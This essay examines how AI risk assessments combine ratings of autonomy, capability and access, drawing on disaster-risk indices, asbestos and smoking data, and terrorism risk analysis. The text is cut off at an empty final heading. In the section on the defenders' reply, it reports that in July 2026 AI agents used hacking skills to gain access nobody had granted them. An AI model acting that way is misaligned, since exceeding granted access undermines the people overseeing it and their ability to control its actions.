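# How autonomy, capability and access combine into AI risk: sum, product or weakest link

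## Autonomy, capability, access and the ways they can be combined

An AI risk assessment is a judgement of how much harm a particular AI system could do and how likely that harm is. The companies, regulators and researchers who make these assessments usually start by rating the system on a few properties. Three common ones, which go by various names, are autonomy, capability and access. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving each step. Capability is how well it performs tasks that could cause or enable harm. Access is the data, tools, permissions and physical controls it can reach. The assessor then combines the three ratings into one verdict by adding them, multiplying them, or taking the lowest or the highest. This choice affects which systems are rated dangerous, and it determines whether removing one property is enough for a dangerous system to be rated safe.

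### The three factors, and generality

A thermostat has autonomy, because it switches a boiler on and off all winter without anyone approving each decision, but it can do nothing else. A chess program on a phone has capability, because it plays better than any human, but it only displays a move and waits. A password manager has access, because it stores the passwords to its owner's email, bank and tax records, but it uses them only when the owner wants to log in.

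The same software can also vary on one factor while the others stay fixed. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, therefore treat autonomy as a design decision. An agent here is an AI system that takes actions such as browsing the web or running code. In their running example, a user asks an agent with a fixed model and fixed tools to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest of five levels, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At the third, the agent plans and does the work, consulting the user along the way. At the fifth, the user mostly watches. To separate autonomy from tools, Feng and colleagues describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator, but which runs in the background all day, working through large volumes of sums without supervision.

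*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, similarly distinguishes what an agent can do from what a company allows it to do. It also caps an agent's autonomy level at its capability level, so an agent at capability level three of five may get autonomy level three at most. This suits open-ended work, where it makes little sense to leave an agent alone with a job it cannot plan, but it fits the thermostat and the calculator agent rather poorly. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a less capable system may get more freedom inside a tightly limited scope.

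Autonomy and capability are harder to separate in measurement than in definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, reports that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. If an assessor takes both ratings from the same test, adding them counts one measurement twice, and multiplying them squares it.

Generality, the range of tasks a system can perform, is distinct from capability, its skill at those tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate several systems for generality on a scale from 0 to 5. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, gets a 1 because it cannot transfer its skill even to a closely related game. Waymo's driverless car gets a 2 and ChatGPT-3.5 a 3. The order is quite different for skill. A scale by Morris and colleagues, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe, puts AlphaGo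 in a class that requires performance at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. It put the chatbots of 2024, which have since improved enormously, at roughly the level of an unskilled person across many tasks. A broad system may have more ways to go wrong, but a narrow one can still do as much damage as its single task permits.

### Five rules

Put each factor on a scale from 0 to 1, and write a for autonomy, c for capability and x for access.

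In the additive model, assessors add the scores for autonomy, capability and access (a + c + x), or divide that sum by three to get an average, which ranks systems in the same order. They can also give the factors different weights. A zero on one factor removes only that factor's share of the total, so a system with no autonomy and scores of 1 for capability and access still averages 0.67. Lowering any one factor, such as autonomy, by 0.1 reduces the average by about 0.03, whether the system plays chess or runs a power station.

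The multiplicative model takes a × c × x. One true zero makes the whole thing zero. The effect of autonomy is now c × x, so lowering autonomy by 0.1 takes 0.081 off the risk when capability and access both stand at 0.9, and 0.001 when both stand at 0.1. Statisticians call this kind of dependence an interaction. People often assert it without writing down a formula; *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to advanced models, gives as its reason for stricter treatment of independent systems that "autonomy multiplies the consequence of any single misuse or malfunction". The product also has a clean reading as a probability. Suppose a harm needs three steps in a row, and each number is the chance of one step given that the earlier steps have happened. Then the product is the chance of the whole sequence. (With several such sequences the scenario models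 add up several products.)

The weakest-link model sets the risk equal to the lowest of the three factors, so a zero in any of them again brings the risk to zero. Reducing the lowest factor reduces the risk by the same amount, but reducing either of the others has no effect until it becomes the lowest.

The highest-factor rule sets risk equal to the largest of the three factors. A zero in one factor therefore has no effect if another is above zero. Reducing the highest factor lowers the risk only until it equals the second highest, and reducing either of the others has no effect.

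The either-suffices model calculates risk as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − c)(1 − x), which statisticians also call noisy-OR. Here a, c and x are the chances that autonomy, capability and access, respectively, each cause harm independently of the others, and the formula gives the chance that at least one of them does. If any factor is 1, the risk is 1, while a factor of 0 has no effect on the result. A small reduction in autonomy lowers the risk by (1 − c)(1 − x) times that reduction, so it helps most when capability and access are low and very little when they are high. In the product model, the same reduction helps most when capability and access are high.

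*Aggregation functions for decision making* (Marichal, 2009) calls a rule for combining numbers conjunctive if the result never exceeds the lowest input, so that it can be high only when every input is high. The product and the minimum are conjunctive. Disjunctive rules, such as the maximum and either-suffices, never fall below the highest input. Averages lie in between and allow compensation, meaning that a good score on one item can make up for a bad score on another. For any system, the rules therefore rank from lowest result to highest as product, minimum, average, maximum and either-suffices, though neighbouring results can be equal. An assessor who switches from an average to a product and keeps the old cut-off for "high risk" will clear many more systems without having learned anything new about them.

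*Selecting Uncertainty Calculi and Granularity* (2013) describes how replacing every number with 1 minus that number turns a conjunctive rule into a disjunctive one, and vice versa. For example, multiplying the safeties (1 minus each danger) instead of the dangers, then subtracting the product from 1, gives the either-suffices rule.

### When adding is multiplying

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

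log(a × c × x) = log a + log c + log x

When an assessor rates things in orders of magnitude and adds the ratings, the effect is to multiply the underlying quantities. Ship safety assessors do this. In the severity index that *Formal Safety Assessment of a Fishing Vessel* reproduces, a rating of 1 stands for 0.01 equivalent fatalities, 2 for 0.1 and 3 for 1. Assessors add this rating to a frequency index that is also logarithmic. If both indices rise in tenfold steps, an accident that is ten times deadlier but ten times rarer than another gets the same total, just as it would if they had multiplied deaths by frequency. One therefore needs to know the size of the steps on the scale to tell whether a risk formula that adds ratings is adding or multiplying the underlying quantities.

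Zero has no logarithm, so a scale of orders of magnitude that begins at 1 cannot represent a factor that is absent. Its lowest rating means "small", and a small factor can still matter when the others are large.

A table in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's paper shows how hard it can be to tell which rule combines the factors. It scores efficacy, their word for an agent's causal effect on its surroundings, which is close to access. An agent with constrained influence scores 1 in a simulated environment, 2 where people carry out its suggestions and 3 in the physical world. Each step up, to intermediate and then comprehensive influence, adds one point, for a top score of 5. But an agent that can only observe scores 0 everywhere, even in the physical world. If the scores are ordinary numbers, the rule is a sum with an exception for agents that only observe. If each point stands for a tenfold increase,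 the rule is a product, and those agents score 0 because one of the factors is zero. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the values heuristics. The one numerical measure they suggest for the levels of influence splits a scale from 0 to 1 into equal thirds, which favours reading the table as a sum.

Strictly speaking, ratings that are only ranks cannot be meaningfully added or multiplied. Marichal gives the example of a city's air quality rated on a scale from 1 to 5. The numbers 1, 7, 8, 15 and 23 would work just as well, because only their order has meaning.

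### Three invented systems

The made-up ratings below cover three systems. One is a trading program that acts entirely by itself, follows a crude rule and has direct access to the exchange. Another is a chatbot with expert knowledge that responds only when asked and can't reach anything beyond the chat window. The third is a general agent with fairly high autonomy, capability and access. The last row shows the same agent with its access removed.

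| System | Autonomy, capability, access | Average | Product | Minimum | Maximum | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading program | 1, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chatbot | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.009 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| General agent | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| General agent without access | 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.96 |

Among the first three rows, the general agent is the riskiest by average, product and minimum. By maximum, it is the safest of the three because it has no extreme rating. By either-suffices, the trading program is the riskiest, and the general agent is only slightly less risky.

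Rules that agree on the order can still disagree wildly about the distances. The chatbot's average is nearly half the general agent's; its product is less than a fiftieth. Weights can upset the order as well. Give capability 80% of the weight in the average and the other two 10% each, and the chatbot rises to 0.74 while the trading program drops to 0.35. Putting a constant in front of one factor in a product does nothing of the kind, since it scales every system alike. (An exponent would do it.)

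Suppose the owner of the trading program can lower one rating by 0.1. Under the product, lowering autonomy reduces the risk from 0.18 to 0.162, while lowering capability halves it to 0.09. Lowering capability is also the better choice under the minimum, but lowering autonomy is better under the maximum and either-suffices. The unweighted average falls by the same amount whichever rating is lowered. Even under a product, the smallest factor isn't always the best one to lower. Halving any factor halves the product, and taking 0.1 from a rating of 0.2 means halving it, which could be much harder than lowering a rating of 1 by a tenth.

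The rules differ most in the last row. Under the product or the minimum, an agent without access has zero risk, however capable and autonomous it is. Under the average, its risk falls by a third but stays well above the chatbot's, and under the maximum it does not change. The product and minimum are zero only if the agent has no access at all. If, for example, a forgotten network connection leaves access at 0.05, the product is 0.032, more than three times the chatbot's score.

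### Two meanings of "weakest link"

The phrase "weakest link" is confusing here because security people use it to mean something close to the opposite. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, applied it to public goods where what everyone gets equals the smallest individual contribution. His example was a low-lying island where each resident builds a stretch of dyke, and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer systems, using a city wall as the illustration. The city's safety may depend on the builders' total effort, on the height of the wall at its lowest point, or, if there are several walls, on the height of the highest one. Varian adds that many real systems mix the three.

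In the dyke and wall examples, protection equals the strength of the weakest stretch, so it is a minimum. If each stretch's weakness is defined as 1 minus its strength, the risk to the city equals the greatest weakness, so risk is a maximum. An engineer who says a network is only as secure as its weakest link is therefore applying the highest-factor rule to the network's flaws.

In the weakest-link model, risk equals the lowest of autonomy, capability and access. The harm needs all three, so someone who wants to prevent it can block whichever is easiest to block. This differs from security, where the links are the defences and a defender has to find and fix the weakest one, gaining nothing by reinforcing the others.

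### Smoking and asbestos: telling a sum from a product

One needs counts of harm in four groups to tell which rule fits the world: people (or systems) with neither factor, with only the first, with only the second, and with both. Epidemiologists have such counts for lung cancer.

In 1979 Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman compared lung cancer deaths among asbestos insulation workers with those among more than 73,000 men from an American Cancer Society study. The men in the comparison group had no more than a high-school education and had worked around dust, fumes, chemicals or radiation. The age-adjusted death rate per 100,000 man-years was 11 for men who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, 58 for asbestos workers who did not smoke, 123 for smokers who did not work with asbestos and 602 for asbestos workers who smoked. These figures come from the researchers' table, which Virginia Commonwealth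 University reproduces from a 1984 medical journal.

If the effects added, asbestos would contribute 47 extra deaths and smoking 112, so men with both would die at a rate of 11 + 47 + 112 = 170. If the effects multiplied, the rate would be about 630, because asbestos raises it about 5.2 times and smoking about 10.9 times. Rounding in the table could put that figure anywhere from 620 to 650. The observed rate of 602 is close to the product and far from the sum. The comparison is flawed because the two sets of men were not followed over the same years, but the resulting error would have to be enormous to turn 170 into 602.

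Later results are less consistent. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* (Ngamwong, Tangamornsuksan and colleagues, 2015) pooled 17 studies and computed two indices. The synergy index divides the extra risk from both exposures together by the sum of their separate extra risks, so 1 means an exact sum. The multiplicative index divides the joint relative risk by the product of the separate relative risks, so 1 means an exact product. The 1979 figures give about 3.7 and 0.93. In the ten case-control studies, which compare patients with people who do not have the disease, the odds of lung cancer relative to people with neither exposure were 1.70 times as high with asbestos alone, 5.65 with smoking alone and 8.70 with both. A sum would give 6.35 and a product 9.6. The synergy index was 1.44, and the multiplicative index was 0.91, with 1 well inside its margin of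 error. In the seven cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, the indices were 1.11 and 0.51, so the joint risk was close to a sum and well below a product.

A larger pooled analysis came closer to the 1979 result. *Exposure–Response Analyses of Asbestos and Lung Cancer Subtypes in a Pooled Analysis* found that among men the joint effect of asbestos and smoking was more than additive and did not deviate from a product. It covered 17,705 patients and 21,813 comparison subjects, according to *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Klebe, Leigh and colleagues, 2019), a review that also supports the product. But the review also reports a 2013 study of North American insulators by Markowitz and colleagues that is hard to reconcile with a product. In that study, smoking alone raised the risk to 10.3 times the baseline. Among insulators without asbestosis, the lung scarring that asbestos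 causes, the risk was 3.6 times the baseline for non-smokers and 14.4 times for smokers. The smokers' figure is close to the sum of 12.9 (counting the baseline once) and far below the product of 37. Among insulators with asbestosis, the risk was 7.4 times the baseline for non-smokers and 36.8 times for smokers, which is more than double the sum of 16.7 and about half the product of 76.

Researchers use "multiplicative interaction" to mean either a departure from a product or a fit to one. *Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking*, a systematic review, uses "absence" to mean that studies found no departure from a product. It lists a cohort of British asbestos workers under that description, while Klebe and colleagues write that data on British asbestos workers "confirmed a multiplicative interaction". For Quebec miners, the review reports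 no departure from either a product or a sum, which suggests that the data are too limited to choose between them.

On balance, smoking and asbestos together raise risk by more than the sum of their separate effects, at least in the case-control studies and among heavily exposed workers. Whether the effects fully multiply seems to vary with the population and the kind of study, and the true combined effect need not match either formula.

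This product also differs from the one in the table of invented systems. Men with neither exposure still died of lung cancer, at a rate of 11. Having no asbestos exposure multiplies that baseline by one, whereas a zero for access in a × c × x makes the whole product zero. On the 1979 figures, the rate for smoking insulators falls from 602 to 123 without the asbestos, and to 58 without the cigarettes. Neither change brings the rate to zero, because neither exposure is necessary for lung cancer. A risk score that multiplies bare ratings assumes that every factor is necessary, and even strong evidence that two factors amplify each other does not establish that.

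## Hazard, exposure and vulnerability: the product borrowed from disaster research

Disaster researchers do regard every factor as necessary, and that is why they multiply. Take a town beside a river. The hazard is the flood itself, meaning how often the river comes over its banks and how high it gets. The exposure is the people and property on the land that the water covers. The vulnerability is how badly those people and that property fare once the water arrives: a brick house survives better than a mud one, and a family with savings recovers faster than a family without. If the river never floods, nobody drowns. Nobody drowns if the flood plain is empty, either, or if every house on it stands on tall enough stilts. PreventionWeb's *Disaster Risk*, a United Nations explainer, gives the formula as

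Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

and remarks that "there is no such thing as a natural disaster". The flood may be natural, but people decide where to put the houses and what to build them from.

Engineers often use "vulnerability" in a narrower sense. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) uses it to mean the conditional probability that a protective system fails, given that the hazard strikes. The example is New Orleans in Hurricane Katrina, where the surge rose higher than some levees, while others collapsed at water levels they were supposed to hold because the soil under them was weaker than the designers had expected.

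### Deaths per year

In 2004 the United Nations Development Programme published *Reducing Disaster Risk*, which contains what it describes as the first global assessment of natural disaster risk. The Disaster Risk Index at its centre uses the formula

R = H × Pop × Vul

where R is the number of people killed, H depends on the frequency and strength of the hazard, Pop is the population of the exposed area, and Vul depends on that population's social, political and economic circumstances. The technical annex gives the reason for multiplying: without a hazard there is no risk, and the same holds if nobody lives in the area or if the people there are invulnerable.

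The index's designers, Peduzzi, Dao and colleagues, later set out the method in more detail in *Assessing global exposure and vulnerability towards natural hazards* (2009). They call the product a hypothesis and specify how each factor is measured. Frequency is in events per year, population is in exposed people per event, and vulnerability is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a flood comes every five years, reaches 10,000 people and kills one in a thousand of them. The risk is 0.2 × 10,000 × 0.001, or two deaths a year. The multiplication is meaningful because the units combine to give deaths per year. A rating of 0.8 for an AI system's autonomy has no unit, and multiplying it by another such rating doesn't give a count of anything.

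Nobody can measure vulnerability directly, so Peduzzi and colleagues estimated it from past deaths. They merged hazard frequency and population into one figure, physical exposure, and let each factor have its own exponent:

K = C × PhExp^α × V₁^α₁ × V₂^α₂ × …

K is the number of people killed, C is a constant, PhExp is physical exposure, and the Vs are national statistics such as income per head. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum, which ordinary linear regression can fit. In the simple product the exponent on exposure would be 1, so that twice as many exposed people would mean twice as many deaths. The fitted exponents, using deaths recorded from 1980 to 2000, were these:

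| Hazard | Exponent on exposure (standard error) | Effect on deaths of doubling exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical cyclones | 0.621 (0.067) | × 1.54 |
| Floods | 0.905 (0.057) | × 1.87 |
| Earthquakes | 1.097 (0.126) | × 2.14 |
| Droughts | 1.373 (0.408) | × 2.59 |

Given the standard errors, only the cyclone exponent is clearly different from 1. The four models explain between 70% and 81% of the variation in (logged) deaths, which is respectable for data this coarse. But this is weaker evidence for multiplying than it looks, because the models are products by construction and only their exponents are fitted to the data. The regression also can't test the claim about zeros, since zero has no logarithm. That claim rests on common sense, which is enough here, because a flood that never happens can't kill anyone.

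The 2004 report and Peduzzi and colleagues both calculate a separate product for floods, earthquakes, cyclones and droughts, then add the results to get a country's total risk. A zero in one product therefore removes only that hazard from the total. For example, an inland country that never has a cyclone can still lose thousands of people to an earthquake.

Cuba lost far fewer people than the cyclone model predicted from its exposure and income, so Peduzzi and colleagues classed it as an outlier. They credit its practice of evacuating people before a storm arrives, an ability that none of the national statistics in their model measured.

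### INFORM and the cube root

A later index gives this ability a factor of its own. INFORM, a joint project of the European Commission, UN agencies and humanitarian organisations, scores 191 countries on their risk of humanitarian crisis. It merges hazard and exposure into one dimension, on the ground that even the most severe event poses no risk where nobody is exposed to it. Its other two dimensions are vulnerability, which covers the condition of people and households, and lack of coping capacity, which covers institutions and infrastructure. Each gets a score from 0 to 10, and the formula is

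Risk = (Hazard & Exposure)^⅓ × Vulnerability^⅓ × (Lack of coping capacity)^⅓

This is the cube root of the product, or geometric mean. It ranks countries in the same order as the plain product, but it stays on the 0–10 scale and is less sensitive to each score. Halving one dimension cuts the plain product by 50% and its cube root by about 21%. A high score also makes up for a low one less than it would in an ordinary average. A country with scores of 8, 8 and 1 has an average of 5.7 and a geometric mean of 4.

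INFORM also states that risk is zero if any dimension is zero, giving cyclones as an example. In theory, there is no cyclone risk if no cyclone can occur, if the area is uninhabited, if the people are not vulnerable, or if the country's ability to cope is ideal. The last two conditions are much less plausible than the first two: some islands are uninhabited, for example, but no country copes ideally with every cyclone.

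A score of zero may not mean that a factor is absent. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek (2024) explain in *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index* that INFORM rescales each indicator so that 0 stands for the lowest value in the past ten years of data, excluding outliers. A country with the lowest maternal mortality in the data therefore scores 0 on that indicator, even if some mothers still die.

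The audit also reports that INFORM's developers reverse the indicators before taking a geometric average, so that low numbers mean high risk, and then reverse the result. The reversed scores run from 1 to 10, which avoids zeros. Consider a country that scores 10 for natural hazards and 0 for human ones such as war. The plain geometric mean is 0, which is absurd for a country with terrible earthquakes. Reversed, the scores become 1 and 10, and their geometric mean is about 3.2, which converts to 7.6 on the original scale. In effect, the developers multiply safeties instead of dangers, as the either-suffices rule does. This makes sense where one hazard alone can cause a crisis. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek describe the reversal as general practice for INFORM's geometric averages, but INFORM's published formula for the three main dimensions does not include it. The claim that one zero brings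 the total to zero is true only if the reversal is not used.

### The equation enters AI safety

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide for researchers working on AI's worst risks, uses the disaster formula Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability for each source of danger. "Hazard" covers both the severity and the prevalence of the danger. The guide illustrates the formula with ordinary safety work. A chemical plant can switch to less dangerous chemicals (hazard), move away from populated areas (exposure) or give its workers protective clothing (vulnerability). A company worried about leaks by its suppliers can choose more trustworthy suppliers, keep them out of rooms that hold sensitive data, or encrypt the data.

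They then sort AI safety research by the term it reduces. Alignment research, which tries to give AI systems acceptable goals and make them honest, reduces the hazard. Monitoring reduces exposure. Robustness, the ability to withstand attacks and unusual situations, reduces vulnerability. A fourth area, systemic safety, acts on all three. This sorting is useful because it shows, without any numbers, that the research areas can back each other up.

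Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation "notional" and write that "×" "merely indicates interaction", so they are not claiming that the terms multiply. Read literally, "interaction" rules out only the sum, because the sum is the one rule of the five in which each factor's effect does not depend on the others. The equation therefore does not imply that removing one factor removes the risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not draw that conclusion either, and they write that adversaries, rare events and unknown unknowns prevent real systems from reaching zero risk.

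Their extension of the formula depends on real arithmetic, however. To account for recovery after an accident, they divide by the ability to cope:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that if people lose control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope may be zero, and that an existential catastrophe is by definition permanent. With zero ability to cope, the equation makes the risk infinite if the slash means division, but not if the symbols only indicate that the factors interact.

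Taken as division, the formula also cannot compare systems when there is no ability to cope, which is the case it was meant for. A system with a tiny hazard and one with a hazard a million times greater both have infinite risk, and a system with zero hazard has a risk of zero divided by zero, which is undefined. INFORM avoids this by multiplying by the lack of coping capacity, which stops at 10. It is reasonable to treat a mistake that nobody can correct as far worse than one that somebody can, but it would be better to do so by giving irreversible outcomes a very large loss and keeping the probabilities separate. A one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would then count as less than a one-in-ten chance.

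Climate research added a different fourth factor, "response", to hazard, exposure and vulnerability in discussions of risk around the Sixth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) adapts this four-part model to the European Union's AI Act and defines response as the existing measures that counteract or mitigate a risk. Its example is software that helps courts assess whether an offender will commit another crime. The hazards are the software's opacity and poor or misused training data. The exposure consists of the legal principles at stake, such as equality and the right of defence. Vulnerability covers attributes that make some people easier to harm, including ethnicity, economic conditions and education. Response covers measures such as governance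 rules.

Ferrigno and colleagues combine hazards, exposure, vulnerability and responses in steps rather than multiplying all four. Hazards and responses determine how likely a harm is, while hazards, exposure and vulnerability determine how severe it is. Likelihood and severity then combine into an overall magnitude, which a balancing test weighs against the benefits of using the system. Because hazards affect both likelihood and severity, multiplying numerical scores for the two would count hazards twice. The meaning of exposure also changes. In the courtroom example, it refers to the principles that the software might damage, but in the severity step the exposed asset is the AI system and its applications. The model can still work as a checklist despite this inconsistency, but a formula would give the same system different scores depending on what the assessor took to be exposed.

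### Where autonomy, capability and access fit

The AI terms correspond roughly to the disaster terms. Capability resembles hazard, because it sets an upper limit on the damage the system could do. Access resembles exposure, and Hendrycks and Mazeika count keeping suppliers out of the room with the sensitive data as reducing exposure. Autonomy is harder to place, but it can be treated as vulnerability. A person who approves each step is something like a levee in New Orleans, and without that person a bad action is more likely to get through.

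The first problem with applying the disaster formula to AI is that it treats access as exposure. Exposure refers to the people and things that a hazard can harm, whereas access refers to what the system can reach. An AI model that only writes text may have no access to anything, yet millions of people may read what it writes and act on it, which exposes them to its mistakes. Disaster researchers' best reason for multiplying is that there can be no harm when nobody is exposed. That reason doesn't carry over to access, because a system with no access can still cause harm.

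Capability is only part of the hazard. Hendrycks and Mazeika also include a system's goals and honesty in the hazard, and two equally capable systems can differ greatly in both. Autonomy affects two terms of the product. Removing the approval step makes it easier for a bad action to get through, and it also raises the frequency of the hazard by letting the system take many more actions in a day.

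The biggest gap is that autonomy, capability and access all describe the AI system, not the people it could harm. In the flood formula, exposure and vulnerability describe the people and buildings in the water's path. If the same agent deletes the same files at two hospitals and only one has working backups, the harm is very different, but the product of autonomy, capability and access is the same. Assessors who want to borrow the disaster formula would need to add a term for the people at risk, because relabelling the existing three factors would not provide one.

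### Cox's critique

Security agencies have their own version of the product, Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. *Definition of Risk*, a training page from FEMA, the US emergency agency, calls it a widely used approach. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticized the formula in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008), using as an example RAMCAP, a seven-step method that the Department of Homeland Security used. CISA's *Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP)* describes the method as a way for infrastructure owners to identify risks and choose countermeasures.

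Cox objects that the three input numbers are subjective and ambiguous. "Threat", for example, could mean the chance of an attack this year or the chance of an attack if the defences stay as they are. Cox also objects to how people use the result. Scores for separate targets do not necessarily add up to the risk of the group, because losing one of two power lines may do no harm while losing both blacks out a city. The scores also do not show where to spend money, because the formula has no term for how much risk each dollar would remove. A site with a high score may cost a billion dollars to protect, while a site with a lower score may need only a fence.

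The objection that matters most for combining factors is that the formula ignores correlations between them. For any two quantities X and Y that vary,

mean of (X × Y) = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y

The covariance is positive when X and Y tend to be high together, and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. If the covariance is zero, multiplying the averages of X and Y gives the correct average of their product.

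Suppose a warehouse alarm is off on 10% of nights, and a burglar comes on 10% of nights. If the two are independent, the burglar finds the alarm off on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of nights. But if the burglar watches the building and comes only when the alarm is off, both happen on the same 10% of nights. The covariance is then 0.09, nine times the product of the averages. With three conditions that each hold 10% of the time, the product is 0.1%, but all three can hold together up to 10% of the time.

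Errors of this size can change a ranking. Suppose a second warehouse has its alarm off on 20% of nights and a burglar comes on 20% of nights, independently. Multiplying the averages gives a risk of 4%, four times the first warehouse's 1%. But if the first warehouse has the watchful burglar, its true risk is 10%, which makes it the riskier of the two.

The factors in natural hazard risk are correlated too. Peduzzi and colleagues found that countries with fast-growing cities suffered more earthquake deaths. One explanation they offer is that newcomers settle on land that was empty because it was dangerous. Their method accounts for part of this correlation by dividing the map into small cells, multiplying hazard frequency by population in each cell, and then adding the results. The totals therefore reflect any crowding into the most dangerous places, which multiplying a country's average frequency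 by its average population would miss. But they have only national figures for vulnerability, so the model misses any tendency for the poorest people to live in the most dangerous cells.

The same care would help with AI systems. An agent might run without approval on 10% of its tasks and be able to reach customer records on 10%. If the two are unrelated, they coincide on 1% of tasks, but if staff waive approval for exactly those jobs that involve customer records, because they are tedious, they coincide on 10%. An assessor who rates autonomy and access separately, averaging each over all the agent's work, can't tell these cases apart.

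### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the product have a good answer to the covariance problem, which is to use conditional probabilities. Ezell and colleagues, who support the product's use in terrorism analysis, define the factors as the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, and the consequence of a successful attack. With these definitions, the formula does not assume independence. For the watchful burglar, the chance of a visit is 0.1 and the chance that the alarm is off given a visit is 1, so the product is correctly 0.1. Ayyub, McGill and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Critical Asset and Portfolio Risk Analysis*, also keep a formula that resembles the product, define every parameter clearly, and estimate the effects of interdependency separately.

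Ezell and colleagues also claim, more modestly, that expected consequences are "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk. They see no fundamental difference between conditioning on knowledge about terrorists and conditioning on knowledge about storms or machinery.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reject that last point because attackers, unlike storms, can respond to the defender's risk assessment. They imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker who knows the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, which the defender may have prepared for, and the bottom two, which look too hard. That leaves the middle one, so the attacks the experts rated most likely have no chance of happening.

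Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one, cutting its toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting each toll to 200,000. Under the conventional analysis, the defender should protect heavily against B because it looks better to the attacker. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and switches to A if it would not. A still has a 30% chance of success. Protecting heavily against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while protecting lightly against both saves 576,000. If the attacker can learn nothing useful, the conventional recommendation is correct.

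Ezell objected that such toy examples do not show that the alternatives would work at full scale, that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that "all models are wrong, but some are useful". In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox reply that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and that analysts cannot account for information that an attacker has and they lack. Both replies are right, but a counterexample does not establish how often the formula misleads in practice. Ezell's question about scale is also a fair one to ask about Cox's preferred alternative, a two-level model in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence that does best against those responses. This model requires the defender to know a good deal about the attacker's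 aims and options.

The defenders are right that multiplying conditional probabilities is sound arithmetic for a fixed situation. Cox's objection applies when somebody changes the situation, which is usually the reason for assessing the risk. Lowering one factor may cause an attacker to raise another. Assessors can ignore this with most software, which does not look for ways around a new restriction. A capable AI agent might, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents used their hacking skills to gain access that nobody had given them. Such an agent's access depends partly on its capability, so assessors have to retest an access rating of zero for this year's model even if it was accurate for last year's.

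## Two scores that multiply autonomy by other factors

Two recent scores for AI agents in business multiply a rating of autonomy by ratings of other factors. The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit security organisation, wrote one for companies that use AI services, in *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025). Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) proposed the other for banks, in *Recursive Governance*. In both, assessors choose numbers from short scales and multiply them. These numbers are not conditional probabilities, which were the best justification for multiplying in terrorism analysis.

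### Criticality, autonomy, permission and impact

The Cloud Security Alliance uses the formula

Systems Risk = Criticality × Autonomy × Permission × Impact

Criticality is how much the company depends on the system. A tool for optional analysis rates low, while one that controls revenue, safety or legal obligations rates high. Autonomy is low if the system only makes recommendations for people to review, and high if it chains tools together, launches jobs or starts other agents. Permission, which this report calls access, is low if the system can only read a narrow set of harmless data, and high if it can change live systems, impersonate users or handle encryption keys. Impact is the most harm that one bad event could plausibly do, which depends partly on how easily the company can undo it.

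The "capabilities" in the score's name are what the system is in a position to do inside the company, so the score has no term for how well the system performs. Criticality and impact describe the business around the system, which partly fills a gap in the product of autonomy, capability and access. For example, the same agent would rate lower on impact at a hospital with working backups than at one without them.

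The Alliance also sorts systems into low, medium and high risk. Companies should apply a core set of the 240-odd safeguards in its AI Controls Matrix to low-risk systems, most of them to medium-risk systems, and every relevant one to high-risk systems. In a press release, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) described the tiers as mapping "directly" to these safeguards, but it doesn't publish cut-off scores for the tiers. It describes them by how bad the consequences of a failure could be, so a company whose system scores 24 has to decide for itself which tier the system belongs in.

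Cut-offs that fit the Alliance's own examples would be hard to find. The Alliance puts an agent that negotiates with suppliers and restocks a shop by itself in the medium tier, because managers can correct its mistakes. Reasonable ratings would be 2 for criticality, 3 for autonomy, 2 for permission and 2 for impact, which multiply to 24. It puts a system that recommends medical treatments in the high tier, because doctors may trust it blindly. That system might rate 3, 1, 2 and 3 on the same factors, which multiply to 18. No cut-off can put 18 in the high tier and 24 in the medium one. Other assessors might choose other ratings, but the conflict would remain, because the tiers depend mainly on the worst outcome, while low autonomy greatly reduces the product.

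### Checking the arithmetic

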